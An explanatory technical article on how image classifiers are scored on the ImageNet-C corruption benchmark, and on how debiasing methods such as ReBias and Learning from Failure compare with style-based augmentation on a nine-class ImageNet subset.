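# Robustness of image classifiers to the ImageNet-C corruptions: how debiasing and out-of-distribution methods compare

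## What ImageNet-C contains and how its scores are computed

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names what it shows, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and researchers commonly train and test them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A network that classifies most of ImageNet's test photographs correctly can still fail on the same photographs once they are noisy, blurred or foggy. ImageNet-C is the usual test of how much accuracy falls. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made it by damaging ImageNet photographs in controlled ways, so that everyone could measure the fall on the same images and with the same formula.

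Researchers have tried very different methods on this problem. Debiasing methods are meant to stop a network from relying on features, such as the background, that correlate with the label in the training data but don't define the class. Domain-generalization methods are meant to produce a network that works on kinds of images it has never seen. Other researchers add distorted images to the training set (data augmentation), adjust the network to the damaged images as they arrive (test-time adaptation), or train much larger networks on much more data. How debiasing compares with these other methods depends partly on what the score measures, and quirks in the score can change which of two methods ranks higher.

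### The images and the rules for using them

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. They wrote 15 algorithms, called corruptions, that each degrade an image in a particular way, and applied every corruption to every photograph at five levels of severity. This produced 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Each image keeps the label of the original photograph.

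The three noise corruptions are Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper speckling that bit errors can cause. The four blurs are defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group contains contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) instead puts brightness in the digital group, so two papers' "weather" averages may not cover the same corruptions.

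Two details of the ImageNet-C files matter for reproducing results. Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruptions randomly within each severity level where they could, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. They also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG artifacts. Anyone who regenerates the noise without this compression is testing on slightly different images.

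Severity levels are set separately in the code for each corruption, so "severity 3" does not stand for a fixed amount of damage across all of them. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and measured how far each damaged image lay from its original. At severity 3, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (a pixel-level measure in decibels, on which lower means more damage) was 26.7 for JPEG compression, 15.8 for Gaussian noise and 12.9 for brightness. Measured damage does not always increase with severity, either. On LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference, elastic transformation measured 0.51 at severity 2 and only 0.21 at severity 3. Measured damage also does not track difficulty for classifiers, since brightness alters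 the pixels more than Gaussian noise does at every severity but reduces classifiers' accuracy far less.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test networks on corruptions the networks had not met, because people cope easily with new ones, such as a new Instagram filter, and because networks fine-tuned on one type of blur in earlier experiments did not cope with other blurs. They therefore set rules on training. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 paper that replaced it discouraged such training and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it. Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed extra training sets, ordinary cropping and mirroring, and other distortions, such as uniform noise. Researchers may therefore train on uniform noise and test on Gaussian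 noise, and the rules do not specify how similar a training distortion may be to a test corruption.

ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions, one per group, for choosing settings such as the strength of an augmentation. They are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. A researcher who tunes on the 15 test corruptions instead has partly fitted the model to the test, even if no training image has those corruptions.

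### Corruption error and its mean

The scores start from top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. Write $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ for the error of network $f$ on the undamaged validation images, and $E^f_{s,c}$ for its error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The simplest summary is mean corrupted accuracy, which is $1 - E^f_{s,c}$ averaged over all 75 combinations. Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred to adjust for difficulty first, because fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. They divided by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

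$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}^f_c .$$

The corruption error (CE) measures a network's mistakes on one corruption relative to AlexNet's, and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. Papers report both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. An mCE of 76.7 means that the network makes, on average across corruptions, 76.7% as many mistakes as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of images.

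Multiplying a model's corruption error by AlexNet's error rate, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published, gives the model's ordinary error rate. AlexNet misclassified 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network and a common backbone (the architecture to which researchers apply a method), has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise, so its error rate is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% and its accuracy is 29.1%. The same calculation for every corruption gives the last column of this table. The results are accurate to about half a percentage point because the published corruption errors are whole numbers.

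| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.8 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 |
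| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 |

The error rates in the last column average 61.0%, so ResNet-50's mean accuracy on corrupted images is about 39%, compared with 76.1% on clean images. AlexNet's is about 21%, compared with 56.5% on clean images.

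Dividing by AlexNet's error makes mCE a weighted average, with more weight on the corruptions where AlexNet's error was lower. Suppose a method raises accuracy by five points on brightness and changes nothing else. The corruption error for brightness falls by 5/56.5, or 8.8 points, and mCE falls by a fifteenth of that, 0.59. If the five points come on impulse noise instead, the corruption error falls by 5/92.3, or 5.4 points, and mCE by 0.36. Mean corrupted accuracy rises by 0.33 points either way. The two measures can also rank methods differently, since a gain of five points on impulse noise is larger than a gain of four points on brightness by mean corrupted accuracy (0.33 against 0.27) but smaller by mCE (0.36 against 0.47). These differences are fractions of a point, so they matter only when two methods are close.

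Hendrycks and Dietterich said that any baseline would work, even one that is wrong on every image. With that baseline, mCE is the plain average error, or 100 minus mean corrupted accuracy. With AlexNet as the baseline, converting between mCE and average error requires the 15 separate corruption errors. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors, which the conversion also requires, to six decimal places.

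### Relative mCE, and an ambiguity in its formula

A network can have a low mCE because it makes few mistakes on any image, damaged or not. To isolate what the damage itself costs, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative corruption error from the rise in error over the clean rate:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)} .$$

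Relative mCE is the average of these over the 15 corruptions. The original formula omits the brackets inside the sums, so it is unclear whether to subtract the clean error at each severity or only once, from the total of five. The published results show that it is subtracted at each severity. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. For Gaussian noise, subtracting at each severity gives (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 1.04, which matches the published value of 104. Subtracting once gives (354.4 − 23.9)/(443.0 − 43.5) = 0.83. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) and *DFM-X* (2023) both include the brackets in the formula.

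Relative mCE weights corruptions much more unevenly than mCE does. Its formula divides by the rise in AlexNet's error, which is only 13.0 points for brightness but 48.8 for impulse noise. A five-point gain on brightness therefore lowers relative mCE by 2.6, while the same gain on impulse noise lowers it by 0.7. Relative mCE also improves if a network gets worse on clean images while its errors on corrupted images stay the same, so the score means little without the clean error.

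Papers also use the metric names differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses "mCE" for the plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's error. *PushPull-Net* (2024) uses both an "absolute" and a "relative" mCE, and the relative one is a ratio to a chosen baseline that doesn't include clean error. Copying an "mCE" column from one paper into another is therefore unsafe without checking the formula.

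### What the first models scored

The 2019 results are now out of date, but most later papers still use the ResNet-50 result as their baseline. All of the networks in the 2019 results were trained only on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
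| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore attributed most of the improvement to better accuracy in general and wrote that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed". That conclusion depends on measuring the loss of accuracy in percentage points. ResNet-50 loses about 37 points to the corruptions and AlexNet about 35. But ResNet-50 keeps roughly half of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps 37%, so by that measure robustness seems to have improved.

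In the lower rows, DenseNets and ResNeXts combine more internal features than ResNets do. DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 even though it makes more mistakes on clean images, and the larger DenseNets and ResNeXts have lower mCEs still. Hendrycks and Dietterich also concluded from this that size and feature aggregation improve robustness more than they improve accuracy, and suggested that corruption robustness might measure progress in representation learning better than clean error does. Shrinking a network made it less robust. CondenseNet, a pruned design for mobile devices, had an mCE of 80.8, and a more heavily pruned version had an mCE of 84.6.

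They also tried some remedies on ResNet-50 that need less computation. Evening out local contrast before classification, with five epochs of fine-tuning, lowered mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. A denoising filter raised mCE to 82.1, probably because it smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise. Stability training, which here meant fine-tuning with uniform noise, made mCE worse at every setting they tried. A remedy aimed at one corruption can evidently increase error on the other fourteen by more than it reduces error on that one.

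ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 differ by one point in clean error but by 8.5 points in mCE, and this mCE gap is probably the most useful number here for later comparisons. A debiasing method and an augmentation method tested on different backbones could easily differ by that much even if neither method had any effect.

### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

Relative mCE was one attempt to adjust for clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed another in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They start with an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while a second model scores 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both sets, but it loses 14 points to the shift and the first loses only five.

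Their solution is to ask how well a model of a given clean accuracy normally does on the shifted images. They took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness, and fitted a line through their accuracies on the two test sets, after rescaling both axes. The fitted line gives an expected shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ for clean accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the distance above it:

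$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

An ordinary model has a $\rho$ near zero, however accurate it is. The baseline $\beta$ is specific to each test set, so measuring effective robustness on ImageNet-C requires a line fitted to ImageNet-C results.

A method with a positive $\rho$ may still not be worth using, because it can lower accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, $\tau = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$, where $f'$ is the model with the method and $f$ is the same model without it. On a test of neighbouring video frames, models with adversarial training (training on images with small worst-case pixel changes) had an average $\rho$ of +6.7 points, meaning they did better on the shifted frames than their clean accuracy predicted. But the ResNet-50 versions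 had an average $\tau$ of −8.5 points, meaning they did worse on those frames than a plain ResNet-50.

Taori and colleagues also checked whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to unaltered photographs. Several of the 204 models they collected had substantial effective robustness on a set of 38 corruptions that included ImageNet-C's. But among models outside the standard group, this had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of ImageNet-style test photographs. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore only weak evidence of robustness to changes other than noise, blur and similar corruptions.

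### What counts as out of distribution

Researchers call images "out of distribution" when they come from a different source or process than the training images, and they use the phrase for two separate tasks. ImageNet-C requires the network to name the object in the image, while out-of-distribution detection requires it to flag unfamiliar images, such as one of an animal that belongs to none of its classes. Flagging a foggy photo of a frog would be correct in detection but would not count on ImageNet-C, where the only correct answer is the kind of frog. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise distinguish their benchmark from work on "unknown unknowns".

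For a fair comparison of methods that do try to name the object, the most important difference is whether they see the test images. In domain generalization, as Taori and colleagues describe it, the training algorithm receives images from several domains (photographs and sketches, for example) but has no access to the test images, which come from a different domain. Test-time adaptation changes an already trained model using the unlabelled images it has to classify. In a simple case, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) recomputes the averages and variances that batch normalization layers store from training and use to rescale the network's internal signals. It does this with 32 unlabelled images that have the corruption and severity under test.

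### Why a corruption is not a broken shortcut

Debiasing addresses a different problem, which *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) explains using photographs of frogs and birds. The paper calls a feature a bias if it correlates with the label but isn't essential to it. Many frog photographs show swamps, for example, but a frog in a desert is still a frog. In the same-distribution case, researchers randomly split one collection into training and test sets. Swamps are then equally good evidence of frogs in both sets, so relying on them doesn't lower a network's test accuracy. In the new-domain case, the training images show frogs and birds in the wild and the test images show them indoors, a setting that doesn't suggest the wrong animal. Debiasing methods address a third case, in which the link between bias and label changes. If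 the training images show frogs in swamps and birds against the sky, and the test images swap these backgrounds, a network that learned to identify the animals by background gets both wrong.

ImageNet-C is a new domain in this sense. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied every corruption to every class, so fog in a test image, for example, does not indicate its class. The training set had no systematic fog, so networks could not have learned a shortcut from fog to label that the test would break.

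Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label $y$, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test. Let $S$ be the set of such features that occur in only one of the two, and $T$ the set that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz .$$

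$D_{\text{div}}$ is diversity shift and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is correlation shift. Heavy Gaussian noise that is absent from training but present at test adds to diversity shift. Frogs shown in swamps during training but against the sky at test add to correlation shift.

Ye and colleagues compared 15 algorithms with plain training, which only minimises the average error, and none was consistently better on both kinds of shift. Invariant risk minimization is designed to ignore unstable cues. On Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses between training and test, it reached 60.2% accuracy and plain training reached 29.9%. On four datasets dominated by diversity shift, it averaged 70.3% and plain training 70.5%. A method's success against a reversed cue is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on new kinds of image.

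*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) deliberately turned corruptions into a shortcut in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It paired each class with one corruption in most of the training images, then tested on images in which each corruption appeared equally often in every class. Accuracy was 80.0% when corruptions were spread evenly over the classes in training. It fell to 22.7% when 99% of the training images followed the pairing, because the network had learned to recognise the corruption instead of the object. In that setting, the paper's debiasing method raised accuracy to 41.4%.

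The way that method works shows why the gain need not transfer to ImageNet-C. It trains two networks side by side and pushes the first to learn whatever is easiest, which here is the corruption. The second gives each training image the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where CE in this formula is the cross-entropy loss (not corruption error), $f_B$ the biased network and $f_D$ the one in training to be unbiased. The weight is high for images that the biased network gets wrong, and those are mostly the 1% whose corruption does not match their class. Clean ImageNet has no such images, since it has no pairing for them to violate, and the weights cannot teach the second network anything about noise or fog. It is also worth noticing that every test corruption in this experiment was present in training, which the ImageNet-C protocol discourages.

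A debiasing method could still help indirectly. If a network trained on clean photographs identifies animals mainly by fur texture, and noise or blur destroys that texture, a network that relies more on outline might lose less accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich had a similar idea when they hoped for networks free of "spurious correlations or cues inessential to the object's class". The best-known attempt to reduce reliance on texture is training on stylised images, which weakens the link between texture and label.

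## Debiasing methods compared on nine ImageNet classes

Two papers evaluate stylised training and the best-known debiasing methods on the same set of tests, including ImageNet-C. Bahng and colleagues ran these tests first, in the paper that introduced the debiasing method ReBias. A year later, *StyleAugment* (Chun and Park, 2021) reused those results and added results for several more methods, including its own. Sanghyuk Chun worked on both papers. The backbone is ResNet-18, which has fewer layers than ResNet-50.

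### The nine-class test

Bahng and colleagues thought training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take too much computation, so they used a subset, 9-Class ImageNet. It groups 42 of the original classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and fish (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, 2022). Chun and Park count 54,600 training photographs and 2,100 test photographs, so one percentage point of clean accuracy is 21 photographs. Random guessing is right 11% of the time with nine classes and 0.1% with 1,000, so accuracies on the corrupted nine-class images can't be compared with the 39% that ResNet-50 averages on the full ImageNet-C.

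Both papers report clean accuracy, mean corrupted accuracy, and two scores meant to reveal shortcuts. ImageNet-A contains web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, often because of the background. For example, the network classifies a photograph of a bee on a hummingbird feeder as a hummingbird.

The other score is texture-unbiased accuracy. To compute it, Bahng and colleagues described each photograph by the correlations between low-level features in VGG-16, an older network, and sorted the photographs by these descriptions into nine clusters. The clusters roughly match textures such as "water" or "face". For each texture cluster $c$ and class $y$ with more than ten test photographs, they computed

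$$A_{c,y} = \frac{\text{number classified correctly in } (c,y)}{\text{number of photographs in } (c,y)}$$

and averaged $A_{c,y}$ over all such pairs. Crabs on grass then count as much as fish in water, although photographs of fish in water are far more common. A network that recognises fish by the water should lose accuracy on this score.

### Correcting the main network with a biased one

LearnedMixin, RUBi and ReBias need a second network that relies on the unwanted cue. When that cue was texture, Bahng and colleagues used BagNet-18, a version of ResNet-18 that replaces many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. Each of its features depends on an image patch at most 43 pixels across, compared with 435 pixels for ResNet-18. A patch that small can show fur or feathers but rarely an animal's outline.

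*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) introduced LearnedMixin for datasets with a known bias, including ones for answering questions about text and images. Its first step is to train the biased network and freeze it. During training of the main network, the loss then applies to a combined prediction,

$$\text{softmax}\big(\log p(x) + g(x)\log b(x)\big),$$

where $p$ is the main network's set of class probabilities, $b$ the biased network's, and $g(x)$ a weight that the main network learns for each image. Suppose there are two classes, the main network is undecided between them, and the biased network gives the right one 90%. With $g = 1$ the combined prediction is also 90% right, so little error remains and the main network changes little. If the biased network gives the right class only 10%, the error is large and so is the correction. The main network thus learns mostly from images on which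 the bias misleads. At test time it works alone.

The main network could remove the effect of the bias term by setting $g$ to zero. The full method, LearnedMixin+H, therefore adds a penalty on the bias term's entropy, $H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j$, which is highest when the term gives all classes equal probability. Bahng and colleagues tested this version.

*RUBi* (2019) has a similar aim but multiplies where LearnedMixin adds. The method comes from visual question answering, where a model can often guess the answer from the question without looking at the image. A branch that receives only the question produces a score for each answer. In the notation of *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), the combined output is

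$$f_C = f_M \odot \phi(f_B),$$

where $f_M$ is the main model's output, $f_B$ the biased branch's, $\phi$ a sigmoid that turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplication answer by answer. When the question alone suggests the right answer, this mask favours that answer, the loss is small, and the example has little effect on the main model. When the question suggests a wrong answer, the loss grows.

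Image classification has no separate question to feed to a biased branch, so Bahng and colleagues used BagNet-18 as that branch and trained it together with the main network. They compared only the training objectives and left out the original papers' changes to the biased model's input, so their results are for adapted versions of LearnedMixin and RUBi.

### ReBias and the independence penalty

ReBias adds a penalty when the main network's internal features resemble BagNet's, and leaves the network's predictions alone. Bahng and colleagues chose this approach because it is easy to build a network that detects little except texture, whereas nobody can list all textures and label every image with one. Ideally, the family of biased networks could capture every form of the bias and nothing else. Bahng and colleagues concede that no real family meets both conditions, so they use a penalty instead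 of a strict ban.

The penalty is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures statistical dependence between two sets of features. Take a batch of $m$ images. For every pair $i, j$, compute how similar the two images look to the main network $f$, using a kernel that is close to 1 for nearly identical features and close to 0 for distant ones, and subtract the average similarity. Call the result $\tilde f_{ij}$, and define $\tilde g_{ij}$ in the same way for the biased network $g$. The simplest estimate is

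$$\text{HSIC}_0(f,g) = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde f_{ij}\,\tilde g_{ij}.$$

It is large when the pairs that look alike to $g$ also look alike to $f$. Reducing it therefore pushes $f$ to separate images that share a texture, and to bring together images whose textures differ. The actual training uses a corrected estimate, $\text{HSIC}_1$, without the bias that this one has in small samples. With the equal weights that Bahng and colleagues gave its terms in every experiment, the full objective is

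$$\min_f \Big[ L_f + \max_g \big( H(f,g) - L_g \big) \Big],$$

where $L_f$ and $L_g$ are the ordinary classification losses of the two networks and $H$ stands for $\text{HSIC}_1$. Training alternates between the two networks on each batch. First $f$ changes so as to classify better and depend less on $g$. Then $g$ changes so as to classify better and depend more on $f$. This second step matters because many different texture-only classifiers are possible, and a main network that differs from one of them may still resemble another. By chasing $f$, the biased network keeps finding the resemblance that remains.

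Bahng and colleagues prove that independence is equivalent to orthogonality for linear networks with normally distributed inputs. If each network has a single output, independence means that their decision boundaries are at right angles. The researchers have no such theory for deep networks and call the general case an open question.

On Biased MNIST, the ReBias paper's set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, ReBias worked as intended when the bias was extreme. When 99.7% of training digits had the background colour paired with their class, accuracy on digits with random background colours was 33.4% with standard training and 64.2% with ReBias. At 99%, ReBias scored slightly lower than standard training (88.1% against 89.1%), and RUBi did best with 93.6%.

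### Reweighting hard examples, and swapping styles

Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, needs no specially built network and no advance knowledge of the bias. It assumes instead that a bias is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the true signal, as *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) puts it. To make the first of its two networks rely on whatever is easiest, the method trains that network with generalized cross-entropy. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) uses the same loss:

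$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gce}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. For $q = 1$ this is $1 - p$, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is $p^q$ times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = 0.5$, an image that the network already classifies with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.95, and one at 10% has a weight of 0.32. Easy images dominate, so the first network commits to the easy cue. The second network then gives most weight to images that the first one finds hard.

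9-Class ImageNet has no deliberately added cue. A photograph may be hard to classify because its texture is unusual for its class, because the object is small, or because the label is wrong, and the weights do not reflect which reason applies.

StyleAugment changes the training images instead of the loss. Stylized-ImageNet, the earlier approach, repaints photographs in the style of paintings before training starts, with one painting per photograph. Chun and Park objected that such images look unnatural and that the network never sees the same photograph in a second style. Their method takes its styles from the other photographs in the training batch, and works as follows:

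1. Pair each photograph in the batch at random with another one, which supplies the style.
2. Compute feature maps for both with a VGG-16 encoder.
3. Give the first photograph's features the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the second's, an operation called adaptive instance normalization:

$$\text{AdaIN}(f_c, f_s) = \sigma(f_s)\,\frac{f_c - \mu(f_c)}{\sigma(f_c)} + \mu(f_s).$$

4. Decode the result into an image and keep the first photograph's label.
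5. Train on the original batch and the restyled batch together.

In the formula, $f_c$ and $f_s$ are the features of the photographs that supply the content and the style. Chun and Park print $\mu(f_c)$ in place of $\mu(f_s)$, which must be a misprint, since the style's mean would then have no effect. One of their examples is a dog with the markings of a butterfly, still labelled as a dog.

### The results

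The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows which rows Chun and Park took from networks trained by Bahng and colleagues.

| Method | Clean | Texture-unbiased | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Reused from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 54.2 | yes |
| BagNet-18 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 18.8 | 31.7 | yes |
| LearnedMixin | 64.1 | 62.7 | 15.0 | 27.5 | yes |
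| RUBi | 90.5 | 88.6 | 27.7 | 53.7 | yes |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 | yes |
| Learning from Failure | 93.2 | 92.0 | 28.1 | 57.8 | no |
| CutMix | 93.8 | 91.8 | 27.1 | 54.6 | no |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 91.4 | 33.4 | 61.5 | no |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 61.1 | yes |
| StyleAugment | 93.8 | 92.6 | 29.6 | 65.3 | no |
| StyleAugment with AdamP | 95.9 | 94.8 | 32.1 | 72.5 | no |

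On ImageNet-C, the two successful debiasing methods, ReBias and Learning from Failure, gain 3.3 and 3.6 points over standard training. Stylized-ImageNet gains 6.9 points, even though it loses 2.4 on clean images, and StyleAugment gains 11.1. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, gains 7.3 points, about twice as much as ReBias or Learning from Failure, although it wasn't designed to counter texture bias. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, gains only 0.4 points despite its high clean accuracy.

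LearnedMixin does worse than the BagNet it was supposed to improve on, even on clean images. On Biased MNIST, it averaged only 15.2% when the test colours followed the training pairing, probably because the main network had learned to avoid the biased network's cue even where that cue was right.

The last row differs from the one above it only in the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the network's weights. It used AdamP, a variant of the Adam optimiser used for all the other networks, which slows the growth in the size of the weights. The switch raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 7.2 points, about twice the gain of ReBias or Learning from Failure. Chun and Park do not give ImageNet-C results for any other method with AdamP, so it is unknown how much standard training would improve with it. In Bahng and colleagues' appendix, the same switch improves ReBias by 1.4 points on clean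 images and 1.7 on ImageNet-A, but the comparison omits ImageNet-C. If changing the optimiser can move a result by seven points, a three-point difference between methods means little unless all of them were tuned with equal care.

The methods rank differently on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-C. ReBias ties with StyleAugment on ImageNet-A but is 7.8 points behind it on ImageNet-C. RUBi beats standard training by 2.8 points on ImageNet-A and is slightly worse on ImageNet-C, while Stylized-ImageNet is worse than standard training on ImageNet-A and better on ImageNet-C. Chun and Park concluded that debiasing helps against spurious correlations and that stylisation helps against corruptions. That fits the distinction between images where a learned shortcut fails and images with a new kind of damage, though Mixup's ImageNet-A score, the best of the Adam-trained methods, fits it less well.

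Chun and Park also tried StyleAugment with a gentler, photorealistic style transfer that preserves edges and changes only colour and light. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 94.1%, but ImageNet-C accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.0%. Most of StyleAugment's gain on ImageNet-C therefore depends on the rougher texture transfer. Mixing the labels as well as the styles also lowered ImageNet-C accuracy, but only to 62.0%.

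### How much of the gain comes from debiasing

The baseline is the weakest part of this comparison. Chun and Park's note about reused weights applies to standard training but not to Learning from Failure, so the latter's 3.6-point gain compares a newer network with an older baseline. All five rows without that note have clean accuracies of at least 93.2%, while none of the reused rows is above 91.9%. Some of that difference could come from the training set-up rather than the methods.

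Later figures make this more likely. Barbano and colleagues tabulate results for the same nine classes, which they credit to Hong and Yang's *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (2021). Standard training scores 94.0% on clean images, 92.7% on the texture-unbiased measure and 30.5% on ImageNet-A. ReBias has the same three scores. Learning from Failure scores lower on all three, at 91.2%, 89.6% and 29.4%. Against this better baseline, neither method keeps its advantage on any score in the table.

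The table has no ImageNet-C column. ReBias might keep some advantage on ImageNet-C, because clean accuracy and corruption robustness do not always improve together. CutMix, for example, gained three points on clean images and almost nothing on ImageNet-C. But the only evidence that ReBias improves accuracy on corrupted images is a comparison with a baseline that was about three points less accurate on clean images.

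Chance variation is also large relative to the gains. Bahng and colleagues trained each network three times and report standard errors for every score except ImageNet-C. Clean accuracy was 90.8 ± 0.6 for standard training and 91.9 ± 1.7 for ReBias, which is no clear difference. The gap on ImageNet-A was more convincing, with 24.9 ± 1.1 for standard training and 29.6 ± 1.6 for ReBias. If the errors on ImageNet-C were similar, a gain of 3.3 points would be about twice its standard error, from three runs. The optimiser comparison in their appendix also lists ReBias with Adam at 93.8% clean accuracy, which is 1.9 points above the main result even though the method and optimiser should be the same.

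ReBias also probably did not reduce the texture bias by much. Bahng and colleagues identified four classes (dog, cat, bird and monkey) in which a single texture cluster holds more than 30% of the photographs. Standard training averaged 90.6% accuracy on these classes and 86.3% on the other five, while ReBias averaged 94.8% and 90.4%. The gap between the two groups barely changed, from 4.3 points to 4.4, although Bahng and colleagues read these results as evidence that ReBias overcomes the bias. Accuracy rose by about four points in both groups, as would be expected from a network that was simply better trained.

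The texture-unbiased score has a related weakness. A measure of texture reliance should clearly separate a standard network from BagNet, which can use little except local texture, but this score is 2.0 points below clean accuracy for standard training and 1.8 points below for BagNet. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, point out that Bahng and colleagues neither explain why they chose nine clusters nor show that texture is uniform within each one.

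### Differences in the conditions

Chun and Park left out AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several distorted versions of an image, and other methods that use image filters, because these methods need a person to choose the distortions in advance. They wanted a method that works without such knowledge, and they wanted to avoid unexpected effects from additional distortions. This restriction is reasonable for a paper about texture, but it removes some of the obvious competitors on ImageNet-C. The 65.3% for StyleAugment is therefore the best Adam-trained result among methods that avoid hand-picked distortions.

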